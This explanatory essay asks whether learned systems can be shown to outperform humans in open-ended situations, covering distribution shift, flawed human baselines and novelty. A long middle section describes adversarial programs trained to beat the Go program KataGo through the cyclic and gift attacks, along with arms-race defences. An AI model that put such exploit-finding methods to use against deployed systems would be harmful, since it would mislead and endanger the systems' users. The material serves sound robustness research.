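# Whether machine learning systems can be verified to outperform humans in open-ended situations

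## How learned systems are trained and tested

In machine learning, engineers fit a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. These programs recognise faces, translate text, steer driverless cars and answer questions in conversation. On some tasks they make fewer mistakes than people do, but people disagree about whether anyone can show the same for tasks in which new kinds of situation keep arising. The dispute depends a good deal on how engineers train and test these programs, which is easiest to follow in a single case.

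### A detector of road objects

A driverless car has to find the vehicles and people in its camera images, and the program that does this is called an object detector. It takes in an image and returns a set of boxes, each with a label from a fixed list and a confidence score. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors to use four labels: car, bus, truck and person. They took their images from BDD100K, a public collection of pictures from vehicle-mounted cameras with the objects already marked. Their training set, the examples from which a system learns, held 12,424 images, all from clear days. Those images contained 139,549 marked cars but only 2,732 buses.

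A detector is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a computer runs a batch of images through the function, compares the resulting boxes and labels with the marked ones, and calculates the loss, a single number that is larger when the match is worse. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch. Mahin and colleagues repeated this until each detector had processed the whole training set 100 times. The aim of training is to find the parameters θ that minimize the sum of L(x, y, θ) over the training set only, where L is the loss, x is an image and y is its correct marking.

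A low loss on the training set is therefore weak evidence of generalisation, which means performing well on cases that were not in that set. A program that simply stored all 12,424 images with their markings would score perfectly on them and be useless on new ones. To estimate generalisation, engineers set some of the data aside before training and keep it out of the fitting. This held-out test set consisted here of 3,563 further clear-day images. Another 1,757 images, the validation set, were used to choose between versions of a detector. The test set should not be used for this because, as Hardt and Recht (2021) explain in the machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, reusing a test set undermines its guarantee, since developers who consult it repeatedly end up with systems that happen to suit those particular cases.

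A detector's error rate on a test set is an estimate of its error rate on the larger supply of images from which the test set was drawn. If each image is scored as right or wrong and the images are drawn independently, the standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of the n test images that the detector gets wrong. With 3,563 images and an error rate of 10%, the standard error is about half a percentage point, so the true rate very probably lies between 9% and 11%. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many images. The formula does not depend on the size of the larger supply, so a few thousand images can be enough to estimate the error rate on billions.

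### The assumption behind a test score

The formula holds only if the test images and the images the car later encounters come from the same distribution, which is the pattern of how often each kind of situation occurs. The same condition applies to polls. 3,563 answers from one town are a poor guide to the whole country, even if the arithmetic is correct.

Classical theory requires the same of the training set. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the condition as P_train(X, Y) = P_deploy(X, Y), where X is the input and Y is the correct answer. This means each combination of input and answer must be as common in use as in training. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compare this to a student who is "tested only on types of problems that were covered in class".

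People often confuse the requirement that training cases resemble those a system will meet in use with the requirement that test cases do. A test score is a valid estimate of later performance if the test cases resemble the later ones, even if the training cases don't. For example, engineers who train a detector on daytime scenes can validly estimate how it performs at night by testing it on a fair sample of night scenes, though it will probably perform poorly. A mismatch between training and use is a reason to expect mistakes, but a mismatch between test and use is more serious for verification because it leaves the number of mistakes unknown.

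Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, describe the step from testing to use as a contract in which people put a model into service if it reaches acceptable accuracy on the test set, relying on their own prediction that the world will continue to resemble the test data. They argue that statistical theory cannot justify this prediction without circularity, because the theory already assumes the resemblance. In their view, the most anyone can defend is a claim of optimality, meaning that a method has the best record so far among those available. This may be too strict for ordinary purposes. An engineer in a factory can have excellent grounds for thinking that tomorrow's parts will look like today's, but those grounds come from knowledge of the factory, which a test score does not provide.

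### When the cases change

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a system was trained on and the one it meets in use. On roads it is the normal state of affairs, since seasons and weather change. Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, lists three forms:

- Covariate shift: the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not. There are more night scenes, and a bus is still a bus.
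- Label shift: the answers change in frequency. A detector near a port meets more trucks, which look the way trucks look elsewhere.
- Concept shift: the right answer to the same input changes, for example because a new rule counts minibuses as buses and no longer as cars.

A shift in the data can make a test score misleading even when it introduces no new kind of case. For example, a detector might err on 1% of clear scenes and 30% of night scenes. If 2% of the test images show night, its test error is about 1.6%. If a haulage firm's lorries meet night scenes 40% of the time, the same detector will have an error rate of 12.6% on their journeys.

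Aaronson and colleagues prove a theorem that covers shifts of this sort. The standard guarantee is that, given enough training examples, any rule from a suitably limited class that fits all of them will very probably err on no more than a small share ε of later cases. Let ρ be the lowest ratio between how often a group of cases occurs in training and how often it occurs in use, among groups that make up at least a share ε of the cases in use. The guarantee still holds after the shift, but the number of training examples has to grow by a factor of roughly 1/ρ. If night scenes go from 2% to 40% and nothing else changes, ρ is 1/20 and the engineers need about twenty times as much data. If the training distribution contains no night scenes, ρ is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee, however much data there is. Aaronson and colleagues remark that most of the cases people care about in practice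 may be like this.

Cases that are absent from the training distribution, or very rare in it, are out-of-distribution. (Usage varies, and the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) applies the term to any test data whose distribution differs from that of the training data.) An example from Aaronson and colleagues shows why the theory does not cover such cases. Suppose engineers train a network to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training image. One rule that fits the data is to identify the animal correctly. Another is to identify it correctly when the pixel is red and give the opposite answer when the pixel is any other color. Both rules give the same answers on every training image, and a test set drawn from the same source would not separate them either. Nobody seriously expects a real network to learn the second rule, but something other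 than the data must prevent it.

Real shifts in conditions substantially reduced the road detectors' performance. Mahin and colleagues tested their five detectors, with no further training, on a second collection called ACDC, from which they used 490 images of fog, 1,661 of rain, 496 of snow and 487 of night. Their measure counts a box as correct if the area it shares with the marked box is at least half of the area the two cover together, and it penalises both missed objects and false alarms. Performance fell in all four conditions, by up to 62.90% at night. That figure is relative, so a detector that scored 0.60 on clear days would drop to about 0.22. Performance fell most for buses and least for cars. Even the detector that lost the most kept about 69% of its clear-day score on average across the bad conditions.

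The bad-weather images come from a different collection, so some of the fall in scores may be due to differences in the streets, the cameras or how people marked the objects. Some objects are also rare, with only 23 buses in the fog images and 22 trucks in the night images. Most importantly for a comparison with people, Mahin and colleagues compared detectors only with one another, and human drivers also see badly at night and in fog. The study shows that a clear-day test score is a bad guide to night driving, but not whether a person would have done better on the same pictures.

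Engineers can repair a shift that they have noticed. Xu used a second network to repaint daytime photographs as night scenes, added these to the training data, and reported better detection than with the original detector. But the repainting network had to learn from real night photographs, so someone had to know that the detector would face night scenes and have pictures of them.

### Systems trained on much of the internet

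Large language models and the biggest image models are trained on data collected automatically from the web. Outsiders cannot list these data, so they often cannot tell whether a test case is new. ImageNet-C, an older test, adds distortions such as blur and noise to ordinary photographs. These distortions were new to systems trained on clean photographs, but Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found similar ones in LAION, a web-scale collection used for training. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect either generalisation or practice on the same distortions. To separate the two, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes filtering such a collection down to natural photographs, so that drawings and other renditions are again unfamiliar to models trained on it. The paper concludes that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalisation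 to new domains. Testing on recent data only partly solves the problem. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) reports on forecasting models tested on measurements made after their training, and the largest advantage in the study appeared in the domain that made up most of one model's training data. The paper proposes holding out whole domains, which requires developers to disclose what they trained on. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) raises the problem of what a distribution shift should be measured from if the test cases may already be in the training data.

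In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt writes that when image recognition dominated the field, model rankings carried over surprisingly well from one data set to another, but accuracies did not, even between similar data sets. (A benchmark is a public test set on which developers compete.) A developer choosing between two models may need only the ranking. The finding gives less support to a claim that a model outperforms people, because the ranking includes only models. If a model's accuracy drops by an unknown amount on new data, it may lose its lead over a human while keeping its place among models.

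### The question and the opening positions

The question is whether anyone can verify that a learned system does at least as well as people in open-ended situations, meaning situations whose possible cases nobody can list or representatively sample in advance. The 3,563 images were informative about billions because they were a representative sample, which is unavailable here. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes this point about conversations with language models. The fact that a statistician can always write down a probability distribution over everything users might type is no reason to think that users will follow it. What they type next depends on their own choices, the model's last reply, the interface and the work they are doing. The same is true of driving, where a car that brakes early changes what the driver behind it does.

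Regulators and buyers have to decide whether to trust a machine learning system before they see how it handles new situations. An authority that licenses a driverless car allows it to drive in conditions that the test did not include, and a company that buys a language model will ask it questions that no benchmark contained. Passengers and patients, who mostly never see a test report, rely on others to judge these systems correctly. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, explicitly addresses buyers. It separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second, and even the second covers only questions similar to those in the test. In comments on another NIST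 document, researchers at Princeton University reported testing 14 leading models in over 500 benchmark runs. They call their findings preliminary but consistent with a growing number of reports from the field that AI agents perform worse in use than their scores suggest.

The philosopher Barry Smith stated the sceptical position in a University at Buffalo press release, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022). He grants that machine learning can produce programs that outperform humans in "completely rule-determined confined settings", but denies that such programs can therefore discover the rules of just any activity in an open environment, as he says human brains do every day. In the book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) go further and argue that machines equal to human intelligence are mathematically impossible.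 Smith's claim concerns what systems can do, which is a separate question from whether superior performance can be verified, since a system might outperform people in open settings without anyone being able to show it.

The contrary view is that learned systems already beat people in settings without fixed rules, and that researchers can measure this by giving people and machines the same unfamiliar cases. Li and colleagues did so with image distortions designed to be absent even from web-scale training data. They report that the best models now match or outperform the best of their 19 human observers, whereas humans had previously been ahead. A defender of Smith could answer that choosing one of sixteen labels for a distorted photograph is still a confined task.

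## What it means to outperform humans

The claim that a system "outperforms humans" is incomplete until someone specifies which humans they mean and whether the system does better overall or in every case. The same test results can confirm the claim on one reading and refute it on another.

### Which humans

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task as the system, under stated conditions. For a program that reads X-rays, the group could be hospital doctors in general, rested radiologists with plenty of time, the best radiologist in the country, or a panel of radiologists who vote. A program could beat the average doctor and lose to the panel.

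Which humans a system should be compared with depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hospital that wants to replace a radiologist learns little from how members of the public read X-rays. The average safety record of human drivers includes drunk and exhausted driving, so a machine can beat that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (artificial general intelligence), a 2026 paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes comparing a system's general abilities, such as reasoning and memory, with those of a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. The people and the system should get the same instructions, answer in the same format and have the same access to tools. The result is the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

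Burnell and colleagues also consider a stricter standard, the best score in the sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. One difficulty is that the maximum depends on how many people took the test, so "better than the best human" means little without that number. If k people are drawn at random from the same population, the best of them outscores, on average, a fraction k/(k + 1) of that population, which is about 67% for two people and 95% for twenty.

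*TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose and design research experiments. Its expert baseline for each task is the best of at least two human attempts. Where only two people attempted a task, the baseline is roughly the 67th percentile of researchers like them. The 24 recruits were unusually qualified. They had research experience directly related to their tasks, had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford, and were each paid for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before starting. They had the same AI coding assistant and time limit as the systems, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. A system that beats this baseline has therefore outperformed a good researcher who lacks some of the tools that researchers now have.

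A more ambitious proposal uses everyone alive as the reference group. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) measure the difficulty of a question as L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly and B is the base of the scale. If B is 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer has level 2, and a question that one in a thousand can answer has level 3. Since no test has been given to a representative sample of humanity, they asked a language model to convert the success rates of known groups, such as pupils who sit international school tests, into estimates for the whole world. They checked the method by using the results of subgroups to predict those of full samples, and the best versions had low errors. But they had no world sample to check the last and largest step,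 which extends the estimates to everyone. The method also uses a language model to help build a scale for measuring language models, which is slightly uncomfortable.

### Faults in existing baselines

Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found pervasive problems in the human baselines used to evaluate AI. Samples were small or consisted of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models answered different test items, and reports omitted the uncertainty of the human scores.

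Similar problems undermined earlier claims about language. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE, a collection of ten tests of English comprehension. (NLU is natural language understanding.) Humans had fallen to eighth place on its leaderboard, and the best systems beat the human score in six of the ten tasks. On most tasks, however, people had answered only a small part of the test. In BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, the human score of 89.0% came from 100 questions, about 3% of the test set, while the strongest of the five leading systems scored 92.4% on the full set. By the formula in the previous section, the standard error of the human score is √(0.89 × 0.11/100), or about 3.1 percentage points. The system led by only 3.4 points, so the test could not establish which was better.

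Low pay and time pressure may also have lowered the human scores. The workers who set the baseline for one reading task earned an average of $3.60 an hour, and those for another reading test, SQuAD2.0, were told to spend one minute per question. Some of the answer keys were also wrong. According to one BoolQ passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key gives "true" for whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, so a careful reader loses a point. Declerck and colleagues point out that a system can still score on such a question, because it may pick up accidental patterns that the training and test data share.

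Some faults in human baselines make machines look worse by comparison. On most SuperGLUE tasks, the human score came from a majority vote. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 94% of the time. A system could outperform each of them and still fall short of "human performance". The systems of 2023 are out of date, but the same problem can affect comparisons with newer ones. A badly measured baseline can be too high or too low, and nobody can correct it without knowing how the researchers produced it.

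Disputed answer keys are a wider problem. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports that people often disagree with the single "correct" label in a suite of common benchmarks, and that a surprising number of tests are described as measuring human-like performance without any human data. The paper is about whether machines resemble people, not whether they outperform them. Still, if most people reject the official answer, a system that matches it more often than they do has not obviously outperformed them.

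Better reporting would solve part of this. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, developers who compare a model with people should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between their test and the model's. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible.

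*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) makes the more basic objection that the field puts too much weight on beating people at separate tasks. This matters to buyers because the realistic alternative to a machine working alone is often a person working with the machine, and a buyer cannot tell from a victory over unaided people whether to remove the person.

### In total or in every case

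Suppose we have chosen a baseline group of people. Let x be a case, such as one X-ray or one moment in traffic, and let D(x) be the share of all cases that are of this sort. Let h(x) be the probability that a person from the baseline group makes a mistake in case x, and m(x) the probability that the machine does.

Average superiority means that the machine makes fewer mistakes over the distribution as a whole:

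Σ D(x) m(x) < Σ D(x) h(x)

Case-by-case superiority means that the machine does at least as well as people in every single case:

m(x) ≤ h(x) for every x

If some mistakes are worse than others, each term in the sums also needs a factor for how bad a mistake is in that case.

A machine can have average superiority and still do much worse than humans in unfamiliar cases. In an invented example, humans make a mistake in 1% of cases, whether or not the cases are familiar to the machine. The machine makes a mistake in 0.2% of familiar cases and 20% of unfamiliar ones. If 0.5% of cases are unfamiliar, then out of 100,000 cases the machine makes 199 mistakes in the 99,500 familiar ones and 100 in the 500 unfamiliar ones. Its overall error rate is about 0.3%, less than a third of the human rate. But humans would make only 5 mistakes in the 500 unfamiliar cases, so the machine's error rate there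 is 20 times the human rate.

The machine's lead depends on the share of unfamiliar cases, which is a fact about the world and not about the machine:

| Unfamiliar cases | Machine's mistakes per 100,000 cases | Human mistakes per 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 299 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 596 | 1,000 |
| 4% | 992 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 2,180 | 1,000 |

The machine's lead over people disappears when 0.002(1 − u) + 0.2u = 0.01, where u is the share of cases that are unfamiliar. This gives u ≈ 4%. Even if u stays at 0.5%, people do less harm overall than the machine if a mistake in an unfamiliar case is more than about 8.4 times as harmful as one in a familiar case.

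An ordinary test would measure the machine's average performance well but would give a poor measure of its weakness on unfamiliar cases. A random sample of 3,000 cases would contain about 15 unfamiliar ones, and the machine would fail in about three of them, which would look like noise in a sample that large. Even an engineer who knew which 15 cases were unfamiliar could only estimate the error rate on them as 20%, give or take 10 percentage points.

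If the machine is at least as good as people in every case, it is at least as good on average over any distribution of those cases. The converse also holds, because if the machine does worse than people in even one case, people do better on a distribution consisting only of that case. Case-by-case superiority therefore means that people can't come out ahead on average, however often each case occurs. A claim of average superiority must specify a distribution, and it may no longer hold if that distribution changes enough.

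Taken literally, case-by-case superiority is nearly impossible to achieve. Many trained programs always give the same output for the same input, so m(x) is either 0 or 1 for any specific input. A single input on which the program fails and a person would sometimes succeed violates the condition. People don't meet this condition relative to one another either. A chess champion sometimes overlooks a move that a club player sees, but is still considered the better player.

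A usable standard has to disregard luck. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) proposes one called human robustness. An imagined all-knowing observer watches the system and may at any point hand some of its decisions to a human of ordinary skill. The system is human-robust if that person, without the benefit of hindsight, would never consistently and intentionally achieve a substantially better result. "Consistently" and "intentionally" exclude lucky guesses, and "substantially" excludes trivial improvements. The standard can be made weaker or stronger by choosing a layman, an expert or a world champion as the human. It also applies only to a stated environment, since it is always possible to construct a bizarre one in which every machine fails, such as a game where the opponent resigns as soon as a human takes over.

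### Go programs that beat champions and lose to a trick

The board game Go is a good test of the distinction because machines are so much better than humans at it on average. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo is a freely available Go program that learned by playing against itself. It has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure that uses the network to look ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program considers before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that, without search, the strongest version at the time played at the level of a weak professional,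 and that with about 128 visits or more it played better than the best humans. At 512 visits, its estimated Elo rating was more than 600 points above that of the world's top player, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games.

This estimate is indirect. Wang and colleagues started from another program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players, and inferred KataGo's strength from matches between programs. The calculation assumes that strength is transitive (if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C), but their own main result is a clear exception.

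Wang and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary started with random parameters and repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, though it had no access to the network's parameters. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones whenever the adversary won often enough.

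Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. It got KataGo to pass its turn too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. After they added a hand-written rule about passing to KataGo, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the repaired KataGo, and it won with a completely different method, now known as the cyclic attack. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

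In the cyclic attack, the adversary places a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a closed ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. At this stage KataGo has numerous opportunities to save its stones, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, but it takes none of them. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the whole ring.

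The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat any human. More search helped KataGo only somewhat. At 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on good consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from lost games where a winning move was still available, and it chose a losing move in all five.

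KataGo beats professional Go players, and the adversary beats KataGo, but the adversary loses to amateurs who would have no chance against KataGo or the professionals.

People can also carry out the attack without help from a computer. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone else and then the strongest program on the online server KGS. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with that handicap would practically never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading programs, including some trained separately from KataGo.

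A forum post about these results is titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Whether that is true depends on the definition of "superhuman". KataGo's average superiority over the games people normally play is enormous, and the attack does not change it. The attack does refute case-by-case superiority, even in a form that allows for luck, because Tseng and colleagues report that an amateur in KataGo's place could defend against these attacks virtually every time. In most of them, the defender only has to capture the small group inside the ring before the ring itself is captured.

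### Attempts to repair the weakness

Another question in the forum post is whether KataGo has one or two bugs that further training could remove, or so many flaws that a new attack will always turn up. Tseng and colleagues tried to find out by testing three defences. To test each one fairly, they trained new attackers against the defended program instead of only replaying the old attack.

KataGo's developer introduced the first defence in December 2022, starting a small fraction of KataGo's practice games (0.08% initially, a few tenths of a percent later) from positions typical of the cyclic attack. This worked against the original adversary, but further training produced adversaries that beat KataGo again. One of them used a new attack, the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly offers two stones and the rules against repeating a position then prevent it from taking a stone back.

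For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of an arms race. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. Each version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had practised on, but the next attacker usually found a variation that worked. The variations differ in details such as the size of the group inside the ring, and human players find them all about equally easy to handle.

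The third defence replaced the network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this design might make the program misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly.

| Defence | Attacker | Visits per move by the defended program | Attacker's wins |
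|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | original cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice positions (December 2023 network) | gift attacker | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions (December 2023 network) | new cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions (December 2023 network) | new cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice positions (May 2024 network) | newer cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 75% |
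| Practice positions (May 2024 network) | newer cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of arms race | last attacker of the series | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds of arms race | last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of arms race | separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | adapted cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

*Beyond the Board*, the team's plain-language account, concludes from the December 2023 results that the attacks have become harder to execute but the defences remain incomplete. The table mostly supports this. After the arms race, the attacker needed 26% of the defended program's training computation to win 42% of games at high search. The separately trained attacker, which needed much less computation, won only 4% of games once KataGo used 4,096 visits. The arms race also made the defended program worse at ordinary Go, as it lost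 66% of its games to the original, undefended KataGo at equal search.

The vision transformer result is weaker evidence than the 78% suggests. That program had relatively little training and, by Tseng and colleagues' estimate, only reached the level of top humans. The total computation behind its attacker was also more than four times its own. The result still shows that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it, since playing only against itself may never lead a program to explore such positions.

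Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer parts. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the probability of a successful attack was 23.91%, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional network with the same training. The mixed network also played better in general. But 24 recorded games are a small, fixed set, and the arms race had already shown that resisting an old attack is weak evidence of resisting the next one. Ju and colleagues' figures would be more convincing if they came from an attacker trained against the mixed network.

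The answer to the forum post's question, at least for networks up to 2024, lies between its two possibilities. Most of the successful attacks belonged to one family, which suggests a single underlying gap rather than a limitless supply of unrelated ones. But nobody managed to close that gap, even with thousands of examples and a clear description of what was wrong.

### An opponent who looks for weaknesses

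A defender of KataGo can reply that this test is unfair, because normal opponents don't spend months searching for a blind spot. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. If the question is how well KataGo does in the games it actually plays, it was right for the cyclic positions to have a weight close to zero.

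The comparison with people is also uneven, because the adversary had an unlimited supply of games against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and Wang and colleagues did not train an attacker against a human in the same way. A human professional who could not learn between games, and who had to play millions of them against a learning opponent, might turn out to have absurd weaknesses too. Amateurs beat the cyclic adversary, but this is not evidence against that possibility, since the adversary had specialised in KataGo. In practice, people are protected because they notice when they have lost twice in the same way. The experiments show that KataGo makes mistakes a person in its place would not make, but not that people are harder to exploit in general.

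The reply holds when nobody who gains from the machine's mistakes can influence which cases it is given. A program that sorts apples by ripeness, for example, will not be given apples grown to deceive it. If the mix of apples stays roughly the same, the program's average performance is the right measure, and it does no harm that the program would misjudge a strange apple it never receives.

It fails for a program that screens insurance claims for fraud, because the people who submit false claims choose what to submit. In the invented example above, the unfamiliar share was 0.5%. A fraudster can make it 100% of his own claims, and by repeating whichever claim got through last time, he can push the machine's error rate on them well above 20%. Engineers can then no longer estimate D in advance, because it depends on the machine's weaknesses. A favourable average offers no protection here, and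 the buyer needs something close to case-by-case superiority over all the cases an attacker can create.

The difficulty of finding weaknesses also offers little protection. Finding the cyclic attack took the equivalent of over 2,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor, but afterwards a person could learn it from game records and use it without further computing. It also worked against programs that their developers keep private. The distribution of cases can therefore change abruptly when one person publishes a discovery.

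Many uses fall in between. Job applicants who face an automated filter are not attackers, and most are honest. But they try different wordings, hear which ones succeeded and copy them, so after a few years the filter receives applications quite unlike those it was tested on. The reply would hold in the first month but become less reliable over time.

Even where the reply holds, it supports only the claim that the system is better on average. KataGo's blind spot existed for years before anyone exploited it, and a very large number of ordinary games did not reveal it. A long record without a certain kind of failure is good evidence that the failure is rare under the conditions of that record, but poor evidence that a person would never do better.

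## What makes a situation open-ended

No two camera images are identical, so a driverless car constantly encounters new cases. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) acknowledges that everything in the real world is philosophically novel, but adds that people expect small variations. Whether a situation is open-ended depends on how the new cases differ from earlier ones and whether a tester could have collected a representative sample of them beforehand.

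### Degrees of novelty

These driving examples run roughly from the least novel to the most:

1. A new case from the same distribution. A car trained on thousands of clear-day streets drives down another street on a clear day.
2. Familiar kinds of case in new proportions. Traffic lights occasionally fail, but a blackout like the one in San Francisco makes dark lights normal for a while.
3. A new combination of familiar parts. A trailer carries a load of traffic lights along the motorway.
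4. A new kind of object. The first electric scooters appear in a city.
5. A change in the rules or goals. A car trained in the United States has to drive in Britain, where traffic keeps left.
6. An environment that keeps producing new cases. Scooter riders discover that driverless cars always brake for them and start cutting in. Engineers make the cars less timid, and the riders adapt again.

The order is rough because a rule change that a government announces a year ahead is easier to prepare for than an odd load on a trailer. Members of SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, used a different classification with eight levels of novelty: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events (*Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, 2023). *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*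 (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) uses two broad categories: changes to how an environment works and changes to the process that generates its scenarios. In the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart, making each push move the cart twice as far changes how the environment works, while starting the pole at a steeper tilt changes only the scenario.

"Open-ended" best describes a source of cases, not a single case. The first two degrees aren't open-ended, since a tester can sample the first directly and can correct for the second once the new proportions are known. Cases of the third, fourth and fifth degrees can each turn up once in an otherwise closed setting, and engineers who know about them can add them to the test. Road traffic is open-ended because it keeps producing such cases, and nobody can list them in advance or say how often each will occur. The sixth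 degree is always open-ended.

*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) reports a definition that makes a similar distinction. Suppose a scientist has a model of the kinds of things in a system and how they behave. Changes that fit the model are mere variation. The system is open-ended if it continually produces changes that require the scientist to revise the model, or even the more general scheme in which the model is written.

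*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson et al., 2025) connects open-endedness to the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where people can measure the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they can't. Before the wheel was invented, for example, nobody could have given the probability of its invention, because anyone who could describe the event would already have had the idea. Milton Friedman rejected the distinction, arguing that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Even if a tester extends this to inconceivable events by putting 1% on "something that isn't on my list", they still have no way to estimate how often the machine, or a person, would make a mistake when that something happens.

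### New to the system, its developers or an observer

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) grades systems by how much novelty they can handle. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every continuation does not generalise at all, because it faces no uncertainty in the game. Local generalisation means handling new cases from a known distribution, as when a program sorts unseen photographs into cats and dogs. Broad generalisation means handling a wide category of related tasks, including situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen, as a robot would if it could walk into any kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, Chollet's only examples of it were humans and possibly other intelligent species.

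Chollet also separates what is new to a system from what is new to its developers. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. The program had no experience of such puzzles, but its author knew them well and had written the solution method into it. In Chollet's view, the developers, rather than the system, solve the problems in such cases, so he wants test tasks that neither has encountered. Unseen levels of a familiar video game don't meet this standard because they are new samples from a known distribution. Web-scale training has since added the opposite problem, because a language model may have processed thousands of examples of a task that its developers have never heard of.

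Molineaux and colleagues point out that if novelty is relative to experience, a human and a machine can never face the same novelty, because their histories are never identical. They therefore define novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of who is in them. Under this definition, both face the same change, though one may be better prepared for it. Unequal preparation needn't concern a passenger in a self-driving car, but it should concern a researcher who wants to predict how the machine will handle the next surprise.

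Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer who watches a system produce a series of things, which they call artifacts. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for this observer if two conditions hold:

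- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). An observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict.
- Learnability: ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T. Seeing more of the series always helps.

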